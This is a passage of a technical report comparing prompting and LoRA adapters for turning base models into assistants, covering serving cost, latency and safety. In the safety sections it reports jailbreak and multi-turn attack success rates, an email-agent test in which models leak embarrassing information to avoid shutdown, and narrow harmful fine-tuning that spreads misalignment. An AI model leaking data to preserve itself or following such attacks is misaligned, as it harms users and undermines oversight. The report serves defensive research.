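| URIAL, 3 demonstrations | 1,011 | 3,560 | 3.3% | 430,000 |
| URIAL, 8 demonstrations | 2,026 | 1,780 | 6.6% | 220,000 |
| URIAL and 30 more | 19,000 | 190 | 62% | 23,000 |

The longest prefix is a poor bargain unless its demonstrations are unusually good, and random chat examples bring little improvement beyond about 30 anyway.

When the prefix is cached, the length of the answers can easily affect the cost per request more than the prefix does. The cached URIAL prefix adds about as much computation to a 250-token answer as generating eight more tokens, so fine-tuning saves nothing if it makes the answers nine tokens longer. In Lin and colleagues' tests, Llama-2-70b-chat averaged 258 words per answer, while the same base model with URIAL averaged 171. For Mistral-7B, the instruct model averaged 155 words and the base model with URIAL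 averaged 186. A model trained on 600-token examples is likely to give long answers, and may cost more per request than the base model with the prompt.

### Memory, and why operation counts mislead

Llama-3.1-8B stores keys and values for eight attention heads in each layer, with 128 numbers per head. At 2 bytes per number, that comes to 131,072 bytes for each token of text:

| | Memory |
|---|---|
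| KV cache of URIAL's prefix | 130 MB |
| KV cache of the 19,000-token prefix | 2.5 GB |
| Rank-16 adapter | 88 MB |
| Rank-1 adapter | 6 MB |

The adapter sizes are based on Thinking Machines Lab's parameter counts. *Block-Diagonal LoRA for Eliminating Communication Overhead in Tensor Parallel LoRA Serving* (2025) gives 167.8 million weights for a rank-64 adapter on the same model, which implies 84 MB at rank 16. This differs slightly from the size used here, probably because only one of the two counts seems to include the output layer.

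Cache size depends heavily on the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, four query heads share each key-value head, which saves memory. Llama-2-7B has no such sharing, so URIAL's prefix takes up about 530 MB in its cache.

A single copy of the cached prefix can serve every request, so storing it is rarely a problem. Reading it is another matter. For each generated token, the GPU fetches 131,072 bytes per prefix token and does 524,288 operations with them, or four operations per byte. An H100 could do 295 in that time. Answering more requests at once does not help, because with ordinary attention software the GPU reads the prefix separately for each of them. It reads the weights only once for the whole group:

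| Answers generated at once | Weights read per step | URIAL's prefix | 19,000-token prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 GB | 0.13 GB | 2.5 GB |
| 32 | 16 GB | 4.2 GB | 80 GB |
| 256 | 16 GB | 34 GB | 640 GB |

URIAL's prefix increases the data read by less than 1% with one user and by about a quarter with 32 users, and it triples the total with 256. It increases the number of operations by 3.3% in all three cases.

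LoRA therefore breaks even in GPU time well before 430,000 requests. On a GPU that sustains 100 trillion operations per second and reads 2 trillion bytes per second, training on 1.8 million tokens takes about 10 minutes. Reading URIAL's cached prefix takes 66 microseconds per generated token, or 17 milliseconds for a 250-token answer, so LoRA saves as much GPU time as its training used after about 35,000 requests. Compared with the 19,000-token prefix, LoRA breaks even after about 1,900 requests. Some serving software reads a shared prefix once for a whole batch of requests, which on a busy server moves the break-even point back towards 430,000.

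### The same sum in money

Hosted services usually charge by the token. If the service charges $c$ dollars for each prefix token, and fine-tuning costs $S$ dollars more to set up than the prompt, then

$$V = \frac{S}{cP}$$

Suppose the service charges $0.30 per million input tokens and a tenth of that for cached ones. These are round, assumed prices, not any company's list prices, and a developer should substitute the current ones. At these rates, URIAL's prefix costs $303 per million requests without caching and $30 with it. The set-up costs below are for Qwen3.5-9B-Base at Thinking Machines Lab's training prices, with 1,000 examples as long as LIMA's:

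| What the developer pays for | Set-up cost | Break-even without caching | Break-even with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| One training run | $3.29 | 11,000 | 110,000 |
| Six runs at different learning rates | $20 | 66,000 | 660,000 |
| Six runs, and answers written by Kimi-K3.1-Pro | $39 | 130,000 | 1.3 million |
| Six runs, and 200 answers written by people | $4,020 | 13 million | 130 million |

Fine-tuning pays for itself fairly quickly if the developer already has suitable answers to train on, perhaps from a public dataset. If people have to write the answers, the savings from shorter prompts will almost never justify the cost on their own, so fine-tuning also needs to improve quality.

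The table also includes no setup cost for the prompt, which is correct for URIAL's published prefix. Searching for better demonstrations costs roughly $18 to $75. At the upper end, fine-tuning on generated answers would be cheaper from the first request.

Some services charge more for a fine-tuned model than for its base model. For a 250-token answer, the cached prefix costs the equivalent of $0.12 per million generated tokens. If the surcharge is higher than that, fine-tuning never recovers its training cost.

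On a GPU rented at $1 an hour, with the same speed assumptions as before, reading the prefix without caching costs about $45 per million requests. Attending to it during generation costs another $4.60, which caching does not reduce. Training costs 16 cents, so nearly all of the set-up cost is in the examples. If the prefix is cached, fine-tuning takes about 4 million requests to recover $19 spent on generated answers.

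### Merged and unmerged adapters

These calculations all assume the fine-tuned model is no slower than the base model. That holds for a merged adapter, which adds no delay when the model serves a single purpose, according to Li and colleagues' survey of LoRA. But merging produces a complete model for each adapter, so two customers with different adapters need two copies of the weights, and the server can't process their requests in the same batch.

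Merging can also erase the fine-tuning if the server stores the base model in low precision. Tran and Yu (2026) explain in *EpiLoRA* that rounding the merged weights discards any change smaller than half a rounding step. If the permitted values are 0.01 apart, a weight that training moves from 0.05 to 0.053 is rounded back to 0.05. Serving programs such as vLLM therefore keep adapters separate and compute their contribution alongside the main multiplication.

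Tran and Yu measured how much latency one rank-64 adapter adds to Qwen3-8B when vLLM, with its default settings, answers one request at a time. The adapter increased latency by 16% with a 16-bit base model, 26% with an 8-bit one and 43% with a 4-bit one. Most of the delay comes from running a series of small GPU programs one after another, rather than from the adapter's arithmetic, since an adapter of this rank holds only about 2% as many weights as the model. On an H100, these programs take about 13 microseconds for each adapted matrix, though reading $A$ and $B$ takes only about one. Lower precision speeds up the base model but not these programs, so the percentage increase grows.

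EpiLoRA shortens the wait by having the GPU fetch the base model's weights for the main multiplication while it computes $Ax$. The GPU then adds the adapter's contribution just before writing out the result. On an H100, this reduced the GPU time that the adapter adds to each token from 1.9 to 0.4 milliseconds, but generation was still 9 to 14% slower than with no adapter.

URIAL's cached prefix should slow a single user's answer by only about 1 to 3%, so a developer who serves an unmerged adapter this way saves nothing and never recovers the cost of training. The adapter's slowdown was measured and the prefix's is an estimate, but the gap is wide enough that the conclusion probably holds. A long prefix reverses the conclusion. The 19,000-token prefix adds about 16% to the data read for one user, and for 32 users it adds several times the size of the weights.

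### Many adapters on one model

Unmerged adapters are most useful when many customers need different versions of one model. *Punica* (2023) describes a system that keeps one base model in GPU memory and loads only $A$ and $B$ for each new version. The base model processes all requests together, while a separate GPU program groups those that use the same adapter and applies its matrices. S-LoRA, a related system, stores adapters in the computer's main memory and copies them to the GPU as requests arrive.

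In *LoRA Land*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024) served 25 fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B from one 80 GB GPU. Separate copies of the model would have needed about 360 GB of memory at 16 bits per weight.

Speed suffers, however. Lanpouthakoun and colleagues tested vLLM on an H100 with up to 32 rank-1 adapters on Llama-3.1-8B, all in GPU memory. Without adapters, the server generated 3,606 tokens per second. With 32 adapters chosen at random, LoRA achieved roughly half of that. Rank-1 adapters are tiny, so a lack of memory was not the cause. An adapter's first multiplication, with rank $r$, $b$ tokens and an input of width $d$, does

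$$\frac{1}{\frac{1}{r} + \frac{1}{b} + \frac{1}{d}}$$

operations per byte. That can never exceed $r$, so low-rank adapters leave the GPU waiting for memory however many requests arrive.

Each step also takes longer when the requests in a group use more adapters. *LoRazor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) kept the group at 256 requests and increased the number of adapters from 8 to 128. The time per step rose from 21.9 to 48.8 milliseconds for Llama-3.2-3B and from 35.7 to 80.0 for Mistral-7B. Part of the increase occurs because vLLM reserves enough work units for the whole group for every adapter, so an adapter with 10 requests gets 16 units when it needs one. Reserving only as many units per adapter as the busiest adapter needed cut the time spent on LoRA by about 28%.

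*Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports only minimal overhead from switching between three adapters on a 4-bit Qwen3-8B. This need not contradict the other results, because three is a small number of adapters, and using any adapter can add overhead even if switching between them adds little.

Two recent methods reduce the cost by using the adapter for only part of each request. In LoRazor, the server drops the adapter after some number of generated tokens and lets the base model finish the answer. With this method and better scheduling, the server handled up to 3.02 times as many requests per second, with an average accuracy loss of 1.8 percentage points. On medical questions, Llama-3.2-3B lost only 0.6 points when the adapter was dropped after one generated token, but dropping it early reduced accuracy more in mathematics and science. These results fit Lin and colleagues'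 finding that base and instruct models differ most at the start of an answer. But the results come from adapters for specific tasks, and a base model left to finish a chat answer might not stop at the right point.

PreFT trains the adapter to work on the prompt alone. The adapter changes the prompt's keys and values, and the unmodified base model generates the whole answer from them. With 512 adapters on Llama-3.1-70B, this gave 1.87 times the throughput of ordinary LoRA. Lanpouthakoun and colleagues also trained base models on the instruction dataset Tülu-3 and tested them on instruction following, knowledge and mathematics. Llama-3.1-8B with rank-16 adapters scored 49.1 with PreFT and 51.3 with ordinary LoRA.

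Over 16 such comparisons, the difference in performance between prompt-only and ordinary adapters was not statistically significant ($p = 0.083$). But ordinary adapters did better in seven of the eight comparisons on the larger model, so prompt-only adapters seem likely to perform slightly worse. PreFT also prevents customers with different adapters from sharing the cache of a common prefix, because each adapter changes the keys and values differently.

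### Frequent revisions and small customers

A developer who retrains the assistant for each revision has to recover the cost of one training run before the next. If that takes 35,000 requests, weekly retraining pays for itself only above 5,000 requests a day, even if the new examples are free. At the assumed hosted prices with caching, the threshold is about 15,000 a day. Revising a prompt adds only the cost of processing the new prefix once.

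A company with many small customers can misjudge when fine-tuning pays for itself if it looks only at total volume. Suppose it has 200 customers, each wanting a different style of assistant and sending 50 requests a day. Their combined 10,000 requests a day would pay for a single adapter within four days. But each customer needs its own adapter, which would take about two years to reach the break-even point of 35,000 requests. Generating examples and trying six learning rates would cost $39 per customer, or $7,800 in all.

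Keeping 200 prefixes of URIAL's length in the KV cache takes about 27 GB, against 18 GB for 200 rank-16 adapters. If the prefixes don't fit, the server has to process them again for many requests. Each customer would then break even in about 70 days by the operation count, and fine-tuning looks much better. Lowering the adapters' rank helps further, since 200 rank-1 adapters need only 1.2 GB. However, the server has to run the adapters unmerged, with the slowdowns that Lanpouthakoun and colleagues measured.

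Bertsch and colleagues prefer fine-tuning on 4,096 examples to prompting with 1,000 when efficiency matters most, because attention to a long prompt takes a lot of compute even with caching. But they also note that serving several specialised models may cost more than serving one general model with a different prompt for each task. If the customers want much the same behaviour and differ only in a few facts or rules, the company can train one adapter on the shared behaviour, merge it, and put each customer's details in a short prompt. All 10,000 daily requests then help recover the cost of that one adapter.

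## How well does each method keep a model to safe behaviour?

A prompt can make a base model refuse nearly all openly harmful requests. But prompts become less effective in long texts and in conversations where a user works gradually towards a harmful goal. In the most direct comparison so far, trained adapters worked better in both cases, but most of the gradual attacks still succeeded and the model's score on a coding test fell by almost half. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals that a model already has, and fine-tuning on bad answers to one narrow kind of request can make it misbehave on many others.

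### URIAL on harmful requests

In the tests by Lin and colleagues, URIAL with eight demonstrations brought Llama-2-7B's safety score (out of 5) almost level with that of Meta's own chat model:

| Assistant | Safety | Helpfulness | Depth | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, URIAL with 3 demonstrations | 4.29 | 4.22 | 3.88 | 200 |
| Llama-2-7B, URIAL with 8 demonstrations | 4.97 | 4.08 | 3.68 | 179 |
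| Vicuna-7B (fine-tuned Llama-2-7B) | 4.60 | 4.43 | 4.04 | 185 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 5.00 | 4.10 | 3.91 | 247 |
| Mistral-7B, URIAL with 3 demonstrations | 4.92 | 4.57 | 4.18 | 186 |
| Mistral-7B, URIAL with 8 demonstrations | 5.00 | 4.52 | 4.05 | 161 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 4.75 | 4.36 | 3.89 | 155 |

Llama-2-7B's other scores fell by 0.02 to 0.20 points, but greater caution may not be the reason. Four of the five extra demonstrations were about mathematics, coding, poetry and a procedure, and the answers became about 10% shorter, which would make them less detailed anyway.

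Fine-tuning does not guarantee refusals either. Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B-Instruct had supervised fine-tuning but no preference training, and both scored lower for safety than their base models did when prompted with eight demonstrations. A LoRA adapter trained only on helpful answers would probably do worse still, because a base model rarely refuses.

The safety scores are based on 200 requests, enough to show that eight demonstrations were safer than three on Llama-2-7B, where the difference is 136 points in total, but too few to separate 4.97 from 5.00. The second gap is only six points in total, and the average would be the same whether the model lost them on six slightly flawed answers or on two seriously harmful ones.

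A test of this size can also miss rare failures. A model that fails on a share $p$ of harmful requests has a probability of $(1-p)^{200}$ of answering all 200 safely. This probability is still 5% when $p$ is 1.5%, so a perfect result does not rule out a failure rate that high. Lin and colleagues also used a fixed set of requests, so the test did not cover determined users, who would rephrase a request after a refusal or lead up to it over several turns.

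### Why prompted instructions fade

In most language models, a rule in the prompt affects the answer through attention. The shares of attention that go to earlier tokens add up to 1, so each token added to a conversation can reduce the share left for the rules. If all tokens got equal shares, URIAL's 1,011-token prefix would get 77% of the attention when the request and answer total 300 tokens, and 1.5% after another 65,536 tokens. Real models can learn to give instructions larger shares, so the decline should be slower. An adapter avoids this dilution because its correction applies to every token the model processes.

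Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional Adapters*, tested how the distance between safety instructions and a disguised harmful request affects Qwen3.5-4B, an instruct model with 4 billion weights. They separated the two with up to 65,536 tokens of a 1908 book, *The Horse in History*. The instructions were either a three-sentence order to refuse harmful requests or a 7,700-token abridgement of Anthropic's constitution, which sets out the values and priorities its Claude models should have.

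With no filler, the short prompt lowered the success rate of this attack by 20.5 percentage points and the long one by 43.2. The benefit shrank as the filler grew, and eventually the prompted model did worse than the unprompted model with the same filler. Adapters trained on the constitution stayed effective at every filler length.

Fading attention can't be the whole explanation, because a model that ignored its instructions would do as well as one without any. The filler also affected the unprompted model, which resisted 44.8% of the attacks with no filler, 52.5% with 8,192 tokens and 35.9% with 65,536. The prompt's influence may also fade faster in Qwen3.5-4B than in other models, since three-quarters of its layers use linear attention, which compresses earlier text into a fixed-size summary.

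A developer could repeat a short set of rules just before each new request, at little cost. Lowet and Kurzeja did not test this. It also would not fix a problem specific to URIAL, which treats earlier exchanges as demonstrations. If a user gets helpful answers to several borderline questions, the prompt contains several more examples of complying but still only one or two of refusing.

### Two corpora and a subtraction

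Lowet and Kurzeja wanted adapters that would resist attacks nobody had anticipated. Their first attempts, trained on examples of harmful requests, worked poorly on unfamiliar attacks. They then turned to examples of good conduct in general, and had Claude Opus 5 produce a corpus in four steps:

1. It extracted principles from sections of Claude's constitution.
2. It invented situations that would put each principle under pressure, such as a reasonable goal that a user could reach by getting round human oversight.
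3. It wrote either a conversation in which an assistant gives advice or a story about an AI character, and then revised it against the constitution.
4. It scored each document, and software removed the weak ones and any that mentioned Claude or Anthropic.

The resulting corpus had about 2,000 conversations and 16,000 stories, or 45 million tokens, and contained no harmful requests or attacks. A second corpus of the same size was made in nearly the same way, but from a handbook on careful work instead of the constitution. The handbook covers topics like balancing thoroughness with economy, but not ethics, honesty or harm. The conversations in the second corpus are about everyday subjects like gardening and travel.

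Lowet and Kurzeja trained one rank-4 adapter on each corpus, starting from the same random numbers. With $C$ for the constitution and $H$ for the handbook, the modified weight matrix is

$$W' = W + \mu\,(B_C A_C - B_H A_H)$$

The number $\mu$ sets the strength and is normally 1. Both adapters learn the style of Claude's synthetic documents, so subtracting one from the other should cancel much of that style and keep what was learned only from the constitution. The difference between the two rank-4 adapters is a rank-8 adapter, which Lowet and Kurzeja call a constitutional adapter.

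The handbook adapter alone made the model easier to attack, so subtracting it might help only by reversing that damage. To test this, Lowet and Kurzeja subtracted the handbook adapter without adding any other. This also made the model easier to attack, which supports their explanation that subtraction removes a shared style.

Each rank-4 adapter has 213,000 weights. At 2 bits per weight, it can store about 430,000 bits, roughly a hundredth of what memorising its corpus could require. The adapter therefore can't store the individual stories, and probably retains mostly what many of them have in common.

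The adapters were trained on the base model, but Lowet and Kurzeja used them on the instruct model without further training. Adapters do not normally transfer between models, but an instruct model's matrices have the same shapes as its base model's and started with the same values. Adapters trained directly on the instruct model resisted gradual attacks better, but they damaged other abilities more and often made the model refuse coding tasks.

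### Adapters against prompts

The table shows the share of attacks that got a specific and convincing harmful answer from Qwen3.5-4B. The first column of results is an average over four fixed ways of disguising a request. The next two attacks try many versions of one request. One varies the request at random, and the other uses a second model to refine it. In the last two attacks, a second model leads the conversation step by step towards the harmful goal. Figures for adapters are averages over three training runs.

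| Defence | Disguised requests | Random variants | Refined variants | Crescendo | ActorAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 76% | 44% | 99% | 95% |
| Short safety prompt | 13% | 16% | 26% | 96% | 90% |
| Constitution prompt | 12% | 32% | 19% | 99% | 92% |
| Constitution adapter alone | 3% | 26% | 19% | 89% | 77% |
| Constitutional adapter (the difference) | 4% | 13% | 3% | 75% | 59% |
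| Handbook adapter alone | 48% | 91% | 99% | 98% | 89% |

Lowet and Kurzeja describe prompts as comparable to adapters against disguised requests. This seems to overrate the prompts, since about three times as many attacks succeeded against them. The difference is clearest in the two multi-turn attacks, where neither prompt helped much. The constitutional adapter helped a good deal more, but three-quarters of Crescendo attacks still succeeded against it, so it is far from an adequate defence on its own.

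Longer instructions did not reliably make the model more resistant to attacks. The constitution prompt has over a hundred times as many tokens as a one-sentence rule would need, yet it did worse than the short prompt against random variants and both multi-turn attacks. Lowet and Kurzeja also tried 20 prompts of each kind and found no large differences in how well they resisted attacks.

They then ran an automated audit for bad behaviour that no attacker had asked for. One model played the user for up to 15 turns, and another scored six kinds of behaviour from 1 to 10, including encouraging delusions and helping with harm. The prompts improved the average score by at most 0.6 points, while the constitutional adapter improved it by 2.4. Refusal steering, which adds to the model's activations a fixed direction computed from harmful and harmless requests, did as well as the adapter here but had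 helped much less against multi-turn attacks.

No adapter improved the self-preservation score. The constitution adapter alone made it worse by about 1.2 points, even though the conversations in its corpus targeted AI systems that take extreme action in their own interest. The model had little room for improvement on this score, so the audit is a weak test of whether such training can help.

In another test, the model worked as an email agent that could leak embarrassing information to reach its goal or avoid being shut down. It leaked in 39% of trials without a defence, 41% with the short prompt, 21% with the constitution prompt and 3% with the constitutional adapter. The constitutional adapter also made the model worse at using tools, which could explain part of its low rate, because a leak counted only if the model made the right tool call. This is unlikely to explain most of the reduction,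 because the handbook adapter also impaired tool use, though somewhat less, and did not reduce leaking.

The experiments tested all these prompts and adapters on instruct models that their developers had already trained to refuse harmful requests, so they do not show how a base model with URIAL's prefix would compare with the same base model with a safety adapter. The models were also small, and the effects were smaller and less consistent on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-4-E4B and Nemotron 3 Nano 4B.

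### What the protection costs

The constitutional adapter did more harm to Qwen3.5-4B's other abilities than either prompt:

| Test | No defence | Short safety prompt | Constitution prompt | Constitutional adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused (XSTest) | 5% | 10% | 13% | 24% |
| Knowledge (MMLU) | 73.8% | 73.9% | 72.1% | 69.6% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 96.2% | 96.3% | 96.2% | 94.0% |
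| Coding (BigCodeBench) | 45.8% | 44.4% | 44.9% | 25.0% |
| Tool use (BFCL) | 78.3% | 76.9% | 71.6% | 64.0% |

Lowet and Kurzeja call the drawbacks moderate, but few developers would accept the loss in coding. Their other kind of constitutional adapter, which adds a learned vector to the activations at each layer, lost only 8 points on the coding test, but its results varied more between training runs.

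XSTest consists of harmless requests with alarming wording. The three runs refused between 12% and 40% of them, with partial refusals counted as half. The run that refused the most also resisted multi-turn attacks best, so some of its protection may come from refusing more requests of every kind.

Developers can adjust the level of protection by changing $\mu$. A service could keep the strength low for ordinary users and raise it for a session that a monitor has flagged. This works only if the server keeps the adapter separate from the model, which usually slows generation.

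The corpora cost much more than an ordinary assistant's training data. They total 91 million tokens, which would cost about $2,300 at the rate assumed earlier for Kimi-K3.1-Pro, not counting drafts, revisions or scoring.

### Safety training with 130 examples

Much smaller datasets can also strengthen refusals. In *Beyond Creed*, Zhang (2026) trained rank-16 adapters for three instruct models on 130 examples. In 100 of them the assistant refuses a harmful request, and in the other 30 it usually answers an ordinary question. Zhang worded one set of safety rules in different ways, and a teacher model wrote the responses under instructions based on those rules.

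One version was a plain list of twelve rules. Another presented them as the commandments of an invented saint, in whom the assistant believes. A variant of this creed replaced 20 of the ordinary questions with ones about the assistant's own nature. The last version dropped all talk of faith and identity and used a direct, professional tone. Zhang then measured how many of the 320 requests in HarmBench, a collection of harmful and otherwise disallowed requests, each model refused:

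| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 59.4% | 50.9% |
| Plain rules | 64.1% | 61.3% | 52.8% |
| Creed | 67.8% | 62.8% | 57.5% |
| Creed and questions about identity | 63.7% | 63.4% | 54.1% |
| Direct, with no creed | 74.4% | 74.1% | 76.9% |

The direct version did best on all three models, so strong refusals did not depend on giving the assistant an identity to defend. The reason is less certain, because its answers were also shorter and more decisive, and the models may have learned to answer that way rather than learning anything about the rules.

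The low starting rates understate how safe these models are, because a quarter of the requests ask for copyrighted text, which the original models almost never refused. On the 159 standard requests, the models already refused 84–91% before training, and the direct version raised this to 94–98%.

Zhang reports no meaningful loss of capability, but the evidence is thin. The four adapters for each model scored within 1 point of one another on MMLU and a science test, but Zhang gives no score for the original model to compare them with. Zhang also takes these results as ruling out excessive refusal. However, multiple-choice tests like these usually score the probability of each option, so refusing too often would not lower a model's score. Gemma did show some signs of excessive refusal, responding with requests for more context when it should have answered or clearly refused.

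The learning rate of 0.00002 was very low for LoRA, a fiftieth of the one Bertsch and colleagues used, so the adapters may have learned less than they could have. Zhang also did not try the same rules as a prompt. The study shows that 130 examples are enough to strengthen an instruct model's refusals, but not whether an adapter of this size protects better than a prompt.

### Safety lost in fine-tuning

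Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals when the training data contains nothing harmful. The handbook adapter is a clear example because its corpus avoided all ethical questions. It made the model less resistant to three of the four disguises and more resistant to the fourth. The success rate of refined variants rose from 44% to 99%. Refusals of harmless requests that look harmful also fell by about 18 points on one test, which suggests that the model became more compliant in general.

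*CSULoRA* (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) found that harmless data does not have this effect consistently across datasets and training settings. A developer who adapts an instruct model therefore has to retest its refusals after every training run and check whether it has lost knowledge. A developer who starts from a base model has to check instead that the training examples include enough refusals.

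Bad training answers are a more serious problem because they can affect a model's behaviour far beyond their subject. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) studied how far this effect spreads, using 12 narrow datasets that combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). Each dataset had 4,100 training prompts and 400 test prompts, with a good and a harmful answer to every prompt.

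The researchers trained LoRA adapters for instruct models with 7 to 14 billion weights on the harmful answers from one dataset at a time, then tested each model on all 12 datasets and on 240 prompts from 29 other subjects. A judge model scored every answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and for alignment, meaning how safe, truthful and helpful it was. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, so gibberish did not count.

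The misbehaviour spread widely, and it depended more on the task than on the subject. A model trained on harmful tutoring in medicine was more likely to misbehave when tutoring in finance than when summarising medical text. Harmful training on either advice or tutoring strongly affected the other, perhaps because both can involve telling the user what to do. Assistants do a lot of this kind of work, so developers should check such answers with particular care.

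The same study found that the damage was easy to reverse. Further training on good answers from almost any one of the 12 datasets brought the rate of misaligned answers close to zero, even when both the subject and the task differed from those of the original data.

However, checking the answers is not always enough. Askin and colleagues also trained models on a misaligned teacher's responses to harmless prompts, and these student models picked up some of its misalignment. Student and teacher had started as the same model, so the result may not apply to a developer who uses an unrelated model. It is still a reason to choose a well-behaved model to generate the examples.

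Bad demonstrations in a prompt can mislead a model too, but their effect ends when the developer removes them.

### Repairing an adapter

CSULoRA is a way to restore an instruct model's refusals after LoRA training without training again. It needs the instruct model and the base model it came from. For each adapted matrix, it computes the change that the developer's own training made:

$$V = W_{\text{instruct}} - W_{\text{base}}$$

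The main directions of $V$ serve as a rough guide to where safety training acted. CSULoRA splits the adapter's correction into four parts, according to whether its inputs, its outputs, both or neither lie along those directions. It keeps the part where both do, and multiplies each other part $b$ by

$$\gamma_b = \frac{1}{1 + E_b/E_{\text{ref}}}, \qquad E_{\text{ref}} = E_{\text{both}} + 0.05\,E_{\text{total}}$$

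Here $E$, the energy of a part, is the sum of its squared entries. If the part aligned with $V$ on both sides has 5% of the total energy and the part aligned with it on neither side has 90%, then $E_{\text{ref}}$ is 10% of the total, and the second part shrinks to a tenth of its size. A part with little energy barely changes. Finally, the software finds the closest matrix of the adapter's original rank, so the repaired adapter is no larger than before.

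Marchenko Breneur and colleagues tested the method on adapters trained to follow detailed instructions, using data that contained a small share of unsafe answers.

| Model | Stage | Harmful requests answered | Instruction following (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Before training | 2.7% | 73.6% |
| | After LoRA | 60.6% | 83.0% |
| | After CSULoRA | 1.7% | 79.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B-it | Before training | 2.5% | 76.5% |
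| | After LoRA | 48.9% | 84.4% |
| | After CSULoRA | 1.4% | 85.8% |

The repair kept more than half of Llama's gain in instruction following and all of Gemma's. SafeLoRA, an earlier method that removes unwanted directions completely, worked on Gemma but left Llama answering 62.1% of the harmful requests.

These results probably overstate how safe the repaired models are. The software counted any answer that contained a typical refusal phrase as safe, so a model could apologise, comply and still pass. The researchers used a single random seed for each experiment and did not test multi-turn attacks. $V$ also contains everything else that the developer's training changed, such as style and format, so its main directions are only a proxy for safety.

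CSULoRA also assumes that the adapter is added to a model that already refuses harmful requests. A base model has no such behaviour to restore, so a developer who turns one into an assistant has to teach it by including refusals in the training examples.

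## Can the effect of a prompt be stored in the weights?

Much of a prompt's effect can be stored in the weights, at least on narrow tasks. A developer can train a model to behave without a prompt as it would with one. In one 2026 test on medical questions and harmful posts, this kept about 87% of the accuracy that the prompts had added. Chat is harder, and there is little evidence on it. Other methods copy the prompted model's internal activations, or train a network to generate an adapter from a description or a set of rules.

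### Context distillation

Askell and colleagues introduced context distillation in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). The same model serves as teacher and student, but only the teacher is given the prompt. Both process the same request and partial answer, and training adjusts the student until its next-token probabilities match the teacher's.

In *Prompt Baking* (2024), the student is the original model plus a LoRA adapter. Write $c$ for the prefix, $x$ for a request, $\theta$ for the frozen weights and $\phi$ for the adapter. Token by token, the loss is

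$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid c, x)} \sum_t D\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid c, x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p_{\theta+\phi}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the prompted model writes the answers $y$.

Suppose $c$ is URIAL's prefix and a user asks for a bread recipe. With the prefix, the base model might start with "Hello" with probability 0.6, and without it with probability 0.02. Counting all other tokens as a single alternative, the divergence at this position is

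$$0.6 \ln\frac{0.6}{0.02} + 0.4 \ln\frac{0.4}{0.98} \approx 1.7$$

Later in the answer, after "Preheat the", both versions probably predict "oven", so the divergence is close to zero. Training therefore concentrates on the tokens that the prefix changes. There may be few such tokens for URIAL, because Zhao and colleagues found that its prompt mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer.

The developer needs requests but no example answers, which removes the largest cost of ordinary fine-tuning. The requests should be varied. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) points out that when training uses a single request, the whole learning signal comes from that request. For 1,000 requests of 50 tokens with 250-token answers, generating the answers takes about a sixth as much computation as three training passes over them, so the break-even volume is close to that of a training run with free examples.

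In exchange, the developer gives up the ease of editing a prompt, because every new rule requires another training run. The student also learns the prompt's faults. If URIAL makes the teacher output "Hello!" at every turn of a conversation, an adapter trained on those conversations will too.

### Training on text, probabilities or the student's own answers

*Skill-to-LoRA* (2026) uses a simpler version, with one adapter for each written skill. The prompted model answers a set of tasks, and ordinary SFT trains the adapter to reproduce those answers. This does not require access to the prompted model's probabilities, but it discards the information they contain about other likely tokens.

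*IA2* includes a small comparison of the two versions using LoRA. With four school mathematics problems as examples, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct solved 28.2% of new problems after training on the prompted model's text, 36.1% after training on its probabilities, and 34.6% when given the prompt instead. On a two-way sentiment test with eight examples, however, the scores were 52.3%, 55.9% and 77.0%, in the same order. Guessing would score about 50%, so eight examples were far too few to store the prompt's effect on the sentiment test.

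Both versions train only on answers that the teacher wrote, so the student never learns to recover from its own mistakes. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026), the student writes the answers instead. An unprompted base model might respond to the bread request by listing more cooking questions. The teacher, with URIAL's prefix in front of the same text, would give those questions a low probability, and training would make the student less likely to write them.

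Ye and colleagues also reverse the order of the two distributions in the divergence, which penalises the student for writing what the teacher would not. The original order penalises the student for missing anything the teacher might write, and this can push a small model to spread its probability too widely. In tests on medical questions and harmful posts, their method beat ordinary context distillation in five of six cases and was 0.2 points behind in the sixth.

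The teacher has to stay fixed. When Ye and colleagues updated it along with the student, accuracy on medical questions was 50.0%, compared with 56.8% with a frozen teacher. With LoRA, keeping a frozen teacher takes almost no extra memory. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) uses one copy of the weights on one GPU for both teacher and student. The teacher is the model with the adapter off and a written constitution in the prompt, and the student is the model with the adapter on and no constitution. Lowet and Kurzeja also start from a constitution, but they train their constitutional adapters on synthetic documents instead of using a prompted teacher.

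### How much survives

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Returns*, measured accuracy before and after on-policy distillation. They used full fine-tuning on instruct models, with prompts that a search had optimised for each model. One task was to answer multiple-choice medical questions, and the other was to recognise hateful or otherwise harmful posts. These are the six cases in which the prompt clearly helped:

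| Model and task | Original, no prompt | Original, with prompt | Distilled, no prompt | Distilled, with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, medical | 65.8% | 79.2% | 77.1% | 75.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 60.0% | 73.2% | 74.8% | 65.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, medical | 51.4% | 61.4% | 58.9% | 63.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, harmful posts | 74.1% | 77.5% | 75.3% | 74.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, harmful posts | 60.8% | 74.1% | 73.8% | 77.5% |
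| Qwen2.5-7B, harmful posts | 66.9% | 75.7% | 73.3% | 72.2% |

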